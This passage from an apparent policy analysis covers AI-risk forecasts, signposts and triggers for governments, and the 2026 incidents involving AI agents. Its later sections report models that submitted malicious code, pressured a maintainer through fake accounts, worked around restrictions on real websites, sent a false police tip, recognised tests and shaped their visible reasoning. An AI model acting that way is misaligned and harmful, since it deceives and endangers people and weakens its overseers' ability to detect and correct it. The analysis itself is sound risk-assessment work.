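The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. For both groups, the most informative event that could happen by 2030 was AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary life. This would include an asset freeze that affects at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

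The experts would nearly double their estimates after such an event. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 13 on average, but almost all of that increase came from one person, who would go from 0.1% to 10%. Three of the others wouldn't change their estimates at all. With so few people, no question scored significantly higher than another.

Seven of the superforecasters also estimated the risk under every combination of four warning events:

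- AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life.
- Experts conclude that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make.
- AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and the world's response fails to reduce the danger.
- Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power.

By then, two of the superforecasters had raised their estimates, which brought the group's average to 0.94%. That average would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four events happened and rise to about 10% if all four did, still below the experts' initial 16.8%. Different expectations about these events therefore can't be the main reason for the gap between the groups, because the gap would remain even if the superforecasters saw all four happen.

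The groups also wanted different evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from a companion project, describes sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out a deeper difficulty: people who disagree often divide the world into different categories, so a shared list of questions may leave out the distinction that matters most to one side. One remedy is for each person to put their own probabilities into the other's model.

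The results are weak evidence about experts in general, because the institute found most of its experts through its funders and its own contacts. All the surveyed experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the study can't show whether forecasting skill or prior opinion explains the gap. The study gives better evidence for the method, since by the superforecasters' own estimates, the interview questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites.

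The institute has since opened some of the questions to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) forecast the probability of extinction, the probability of four of the warning events, and how each event would change the extinction forecast. Researchers can start checking in 2030 whether people change their minds as much as they predicted.

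### Forecasts that depend on what people do

An official can't learn from a probability alone whether a policy would change it. Sarma and colleagues at RAND think this is one reason decision-makers have used forecasts so little, so they recommend conditional questions about policies.

The wording of such questions matters a great deal because a conditional forecast can mix the effect of an action with people's reasons for taking it. Days when many people carry umbrellas are more likely to be rainy, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. The institute's trees have the same limitation because its interviewers didn't ask people to include only causes.

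Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. Without a treaty, the chance of takeover is 40% in the dangerous world and 2% in the safe one, and a treaty halves the risk in both. Governments are more likely to sign when they see danger, so they do so 60% of the time in the dangerous world and 10% of the time in the safe one. The chance of takeover is then:

- with a treaty, (0.6 × 20% + 0.1 × 1%) ÷ 0.7, or about 17%
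- without a treaty, (0.4 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%) ÷ 1.3, or about 14%

A treaty halves the risk of takeover in either world. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who compared them would conclude that treaties make takeover more likely. The forecaster should have been asked to imagine the same world with and without the treaty, holding the danger of the technology fixed.

Even a good forecast won't settle what to do. Sarma and colleagues note that two people can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they have different values, powers or tolerance for risk. They also compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

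### What published estimates measure

Published estimates of AI risk often differ partly because they are about different events.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study, 2023 | Fewer than 5,000 people alive at some point before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause | 16.8% (mean) |
| Superforecasters in the same study, 2023 | The same | 0.25% (mean) |
| Experts in the institute's 2022 tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
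| The AI Futures team | Human extinction from misaligned AI | 10–30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | A catastrophe, if the world stays on its present course | About 70% |

None of these is an estimate of the probability of takeover. A takeover that left people alive wouldn't count as extinction. And if terrorists used an obedient AI to design a plague that killed nearly everyone, that would count in the first three rows, although no AI had taken control.

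Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe and LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Field also reports that in a survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%.

Field surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning to find out what explains such differences. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The two groups partly disagree about which branches belong in the model, and averaging their probabilities would hide that disagreement. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic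 risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic ideas better, but people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

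Surveys about when AI will reach a certain level do not estimate risk, and their results depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Those answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced greatly since.

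One person could hold both Kokotajlo's view and that of the AI Futures team, which he leads, even though his 70% is far above the team's range. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the world stays on its present course, and that the chance of catastrophe is 70% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%. If two-fifths of those catastrophes are extinctions caused by misaligned AI, the chance of such an extinction is 20%, in the middle of the team's range. If governments then cut the chance of staying on the present course from 60% to 20%, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall to 30%, but the 70% figure would not change.

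## Using signposts and triggers while the path is unknown

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before anyone knows which scenario is unfolding, and without agreeing on how likely each one is. They can decide in advance what to watch for and what to do when they see it. A signpost is a sign that the world is moving towards one scenario rather than another, such as a company handing more of its research to AI. A trigger is a preset value of that signpost at which a named person or organisation reviews a plan or takes a stated action.

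### Plans that can change

In robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues favoured for climate policy, analysts find the futures where a plan fails, revise the plan and test it again. In the 2000s, RAND analysts used this approach to test a southern California water agency's plan against about 200 futures. The plan did badly mainly where rainfall dropped sharply, imported supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could watch for that combination, and invest in conservation and recycling, without knowing how likely the combination was.

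A plan for AI could go through the same process. Suppose a government intends to wait for a warning and then spend nine months moving essential services out of reach of a dangerous system. An analyst tests this plan in 1,000 invented futures. In 200 of them, no warning comes. In the other 800, the warnings are spread evenly between zero and 24 months before the point of no return.

- The original plan fails in the 200 futures without a warning and in 9/24 of the rest, which makes 500 failures.
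- If officials agree on the response in advance and cut it to three months, the plan fails in 200 + 100 = 300.
- If they add a permanent safeguard that works in half of the futures without a warning, it fails in 200.

These are counts of tested cases, so they don't mean that the final plan has an 80% chance of working. They show which weakness each revision removes. They also show that responding faster can't help officials in cases where nobody detects the danger in advance.

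Adaptive pathways add a timetable, in which planners take some steps now, define the conditions for switching to others, and protect the options they may need later. Under London's long-term flood plan, for example, officials maintain the existing defences, keep land available for bigger ones and monitor the sea level. In 2023 they moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

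For AI, the options worth protecting include a verified slowdown, which is possible only if somebody has already built the equipment to check compliance. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assessed their argument and found support for the claim that research automation is advancing rapidly. It found less understanding of how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be, but still thought some preparation was justified.

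Two RAND strategies also emphasise keeping options open. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, describes another RAND proposal, "Freedom of Action", under which America would spend money now to preserve its choices. A government following either strategy would still need a switching rule, because keeping options open doesn't settle when to use them.

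### A trigger with a deadline

A working trigger needs five parts. The values in this example are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Signpost | Share of a company's research projects that AI completes without human help, measured monthly by outside evaluators |
| Threshold | 20% |
| Responsible actor | A national AI regulator |
| Response | The company goes back to an older model for research and puts monitoring under independent control |
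| Time needed | Six months: one to confirm the figure, one to decide and four to make the change |

The threshold depends on the other parts. Suppose that once the share reaches 80%, people understand too little of the research to notice sabotage. If the share doubles every D months and the response takes R months, the highest safe threshold is

80% ÷ 2^(R/D).

| Doubling time | Two-month response | Six-month response | Nine-month response |
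|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 40% | 28% |
| 3 months | 50% | 20% | 10% |

A threshold of 40% is therefore safe with a six-month response if the share doubles every six months. If it doubles every three months, the share reaches 80% halfway through the response. Growth would probably slow as the share approached 100%, which would give the regulator a little more time. Whether a threshold is safe depends largely on how fast the share is rising and how quickly officials can act.

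### RAND's proposed triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI systems showing that they can complete multiweek software engineering projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would require planners to revise assumptions based on a slower arrival of human-level AI.

As worded, these triggers call for a reassessment but don't specify who would do it or by when. This is partly deliberate. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and people dispute what they mean once they are reached. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, but no single one of these milestones has changed policy much.

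The warning is sensible for drastic measures, but officials who follow it could let every threshold pass without acting. One compromise is to require a review whenever a threshold is crossed, without deciding the outcome in advance. For example, a named official might have 30 days to publish either a change of plan or the reasons for keeping the old one.

The software trigger has been reached for projects whose results a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI often completes very large tasks of this kind when they don't need many new ideas. Its author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete half of even those tasks that would take a person years. The author also updated their forecast, as the trigger is meant to make planners do, raising their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end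 of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

For messier work, the trigger still looks some way off, since Naam's estimates for real research tasks are in minutes, not weeks. The signpost can also stop measuring progress, as METR's earlier set of tasks nearly had by February.

The best evidence on research automation comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which ended in October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in control of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies'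 models lowers the figure to 1.4.

None of these figures is a share of research, so comparing them with RAND's 50% takes some guesswork. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Suppose AI makes a share f of the research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

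1 ÷ (1 − f + f/12),

which equals 1.9 when f is about 52%. But METR tentatively credits AI with only about 80% of the acceleration, which would make AI's own contribution a 1.72-fold speed-up and f about 46%. The calculation is crude, since people judge their own productivity badly and AI was already helping before the acceleration began. It does show that the same evidence can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how somebody does the accounting. Planners should treat the trigger as close enough to start the review.

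### The fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published another possible signpost, the prediction loss of its base models. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical p of about 37%, and a loss of 0.80 to about 45%.

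These changes look small, but they have come with large differences in ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that it calls transformative. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague at METR fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

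This is evidence for the faster scenarios, but like METR's time horizons, it measures only capability. It also doesn't show that AI is now improving itself. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to turn the signpost into a trigger. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems. He expects new abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had already begun answering long-standing mathematical questions. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under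 five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate, so a limit at 0.70 would leave little time to develop better monitoring.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the higher-scoring o3.

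A limit on loss could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue rewards in unintended ways. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. This combination would be harder to game, but it would also give companies more to argue about when the measures disagreed.

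### Checking AI 2027 against events

A scenario's dated predictions can serve as signposts. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive about 35 months after publication, in early 2028.

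The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that around the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. In the spring, the project brought its dates forward again as stronger models appeared. Following METR's findings about Anthropic, Mowshowitz judges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration of AI R&D is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor.) The comparison is loose because the scenario's multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, while METR measured the growth of benchmark scores.

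Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted on some measures and on or ahead of schedule on others. If Naam is correct, the scenario also greatly overestimated the length of real-world tasks that AI can complete. Sarma and colleagues think the choice between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice compared with the general shift to earlier dates. But three more years could decide whether a government that needs 19 months to respond to a warning, as in the earlier example, finishes in time.

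Even a perfect score so far would tell us nothing about which of the scenario's endings to expect, since the race and slowdown endings share every event until October 2027. It could still raise the chance of takeover by making slower futures less likely. Suppose we begin with three possibilities:

| Future | Starting probability | Chance of the fast progress we observe | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
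| Fast progress, then takeover | 20% | 80% | 36% |
| Fast progress, people keep control | 20% | 80% | 36% |
| Slow progress, no takeover | 60% | 20% | 27% |

The chance of takeover rises from 20% to 36%, but takeover and control remain equally likely given fast progress. Only evidence that is more likely under one outcome than the other can change that, such as whether investigators can catch a scheming system or whether America and China can check each other's compliance.

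### What the warnings of 2026 changed

Several incidents in 2026 gave companies and governments evidence about how AI agents behave outside a closed test. In July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted, according to the institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

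When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so the failure wasn't simply ignorance of what counts as harm. Still, the test ran with safeguards removed, and it doesn't show that the model had a lasting plan to gain power.

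On October 9, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Usually a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. A trigger can't prompt a response until someone notices the event, and according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, this incident took two months to be found and reported, a delay the police called unacceptable.

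Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This closed the route the models had used in those tests, but it didn't restrict training or the use of AI in research.

The broader response has been slower. The Indian Express reports that after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Amodei published his essay on September 12, during METR's investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). There is no sign yet that the call has slowed anyone down, though it may be too soon to expect much effect.

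Since August 2, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their systems. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers these tests.

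In response to the warnings, the company closest to the problem made a narrow technical change within months, but the regulator with legal authority was still preparing to investigate nearly five months after the July test. Nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to such an incident, so each organisation had to decide afterwards. Europe's procedure would be too slow for a more dangerous event that needed a decision within weeks.

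### False alarms and moved thresholds

A signpost can also be triggered by something other than the development it was meant to detect. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep fall in loss reflects OpenAI catching up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

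There is a similar explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, it would be odd for the later jump to look so much like the earlier one, which happened before coding agents were good enough to help.

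Both objections are plausible, and they should become easier to settle over the next year. Progress should return to a steady pace if a company was catching up, but keep accelerating if a feedback loop is driving it. But waiting a year for a clear answer could use up the time the trigger was supposed to provide.

Officials can instead scale their response to the strength of the evidence. Suppose 10% of periods are dangerous, and a signpost fires in 80% of those and 20% of the others. When it fires, the chance of danger is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If officials wait for two independent signposts like this to fire, the chance is 64%, but they miss 36% of dangerous periods instead of 20%. One signpost might therefore justify extra inspections and a rehearsal of the emergency plan, while two might justify a halt. Loss and benchmark scores from the same few companies aren't fully independent,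 so the second signpost would add less evidence than this calculation suggests.

People can also change a threshold when they reach it. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it activated stricter protections its safety policy already required. The trigger worked, but about a week earlier the company had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders who might steal the model.

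A related problem is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Judging from METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thinks the company has passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

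Anthropic has promised its own report on where it stands and what new safety measures it will take. It may have good reasons to revise the threshold, since one written before anyone had seen the technology can turn out to be a poor one. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether those reasons are good. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Giving an outside body both the data and the authority to declare a threshold crossed would reduce the temptation to move it.

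### Paths that give no warning

Triggers help least on paths that are very fast or well concealed. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if human-level AI arrived in the late 2020s, and that the most important decisions might come before the evidence was clear. Much of that evidence also appears first inside companies. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so anyone watching only public models would have noticed the acceleration late.

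Concealment can make a signpost misleading. In the UK AI Security Institute's July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Larger models may be better aligned or better at recognising a test, and Kaplan acknowledges that this awareness complicates the result. Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its visible reasoning when instructed to, which makes that reasoning a less reliable warning.

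For such paths, people need safeguards that don't depend on a signpost appearing first. Kaplan proposes that companies delay the internal use of each new frontier model before it helps to build its successor. The delay would apply even to models that passed every test, giving evaluators time to look for anything the tests had missed. But a two-month wait would usually keep Anthropic's researchers at least one model behind, since the company finished training three of its internal models between July and October. Companies would probably accept such a delay only if their rivals had to wait too.
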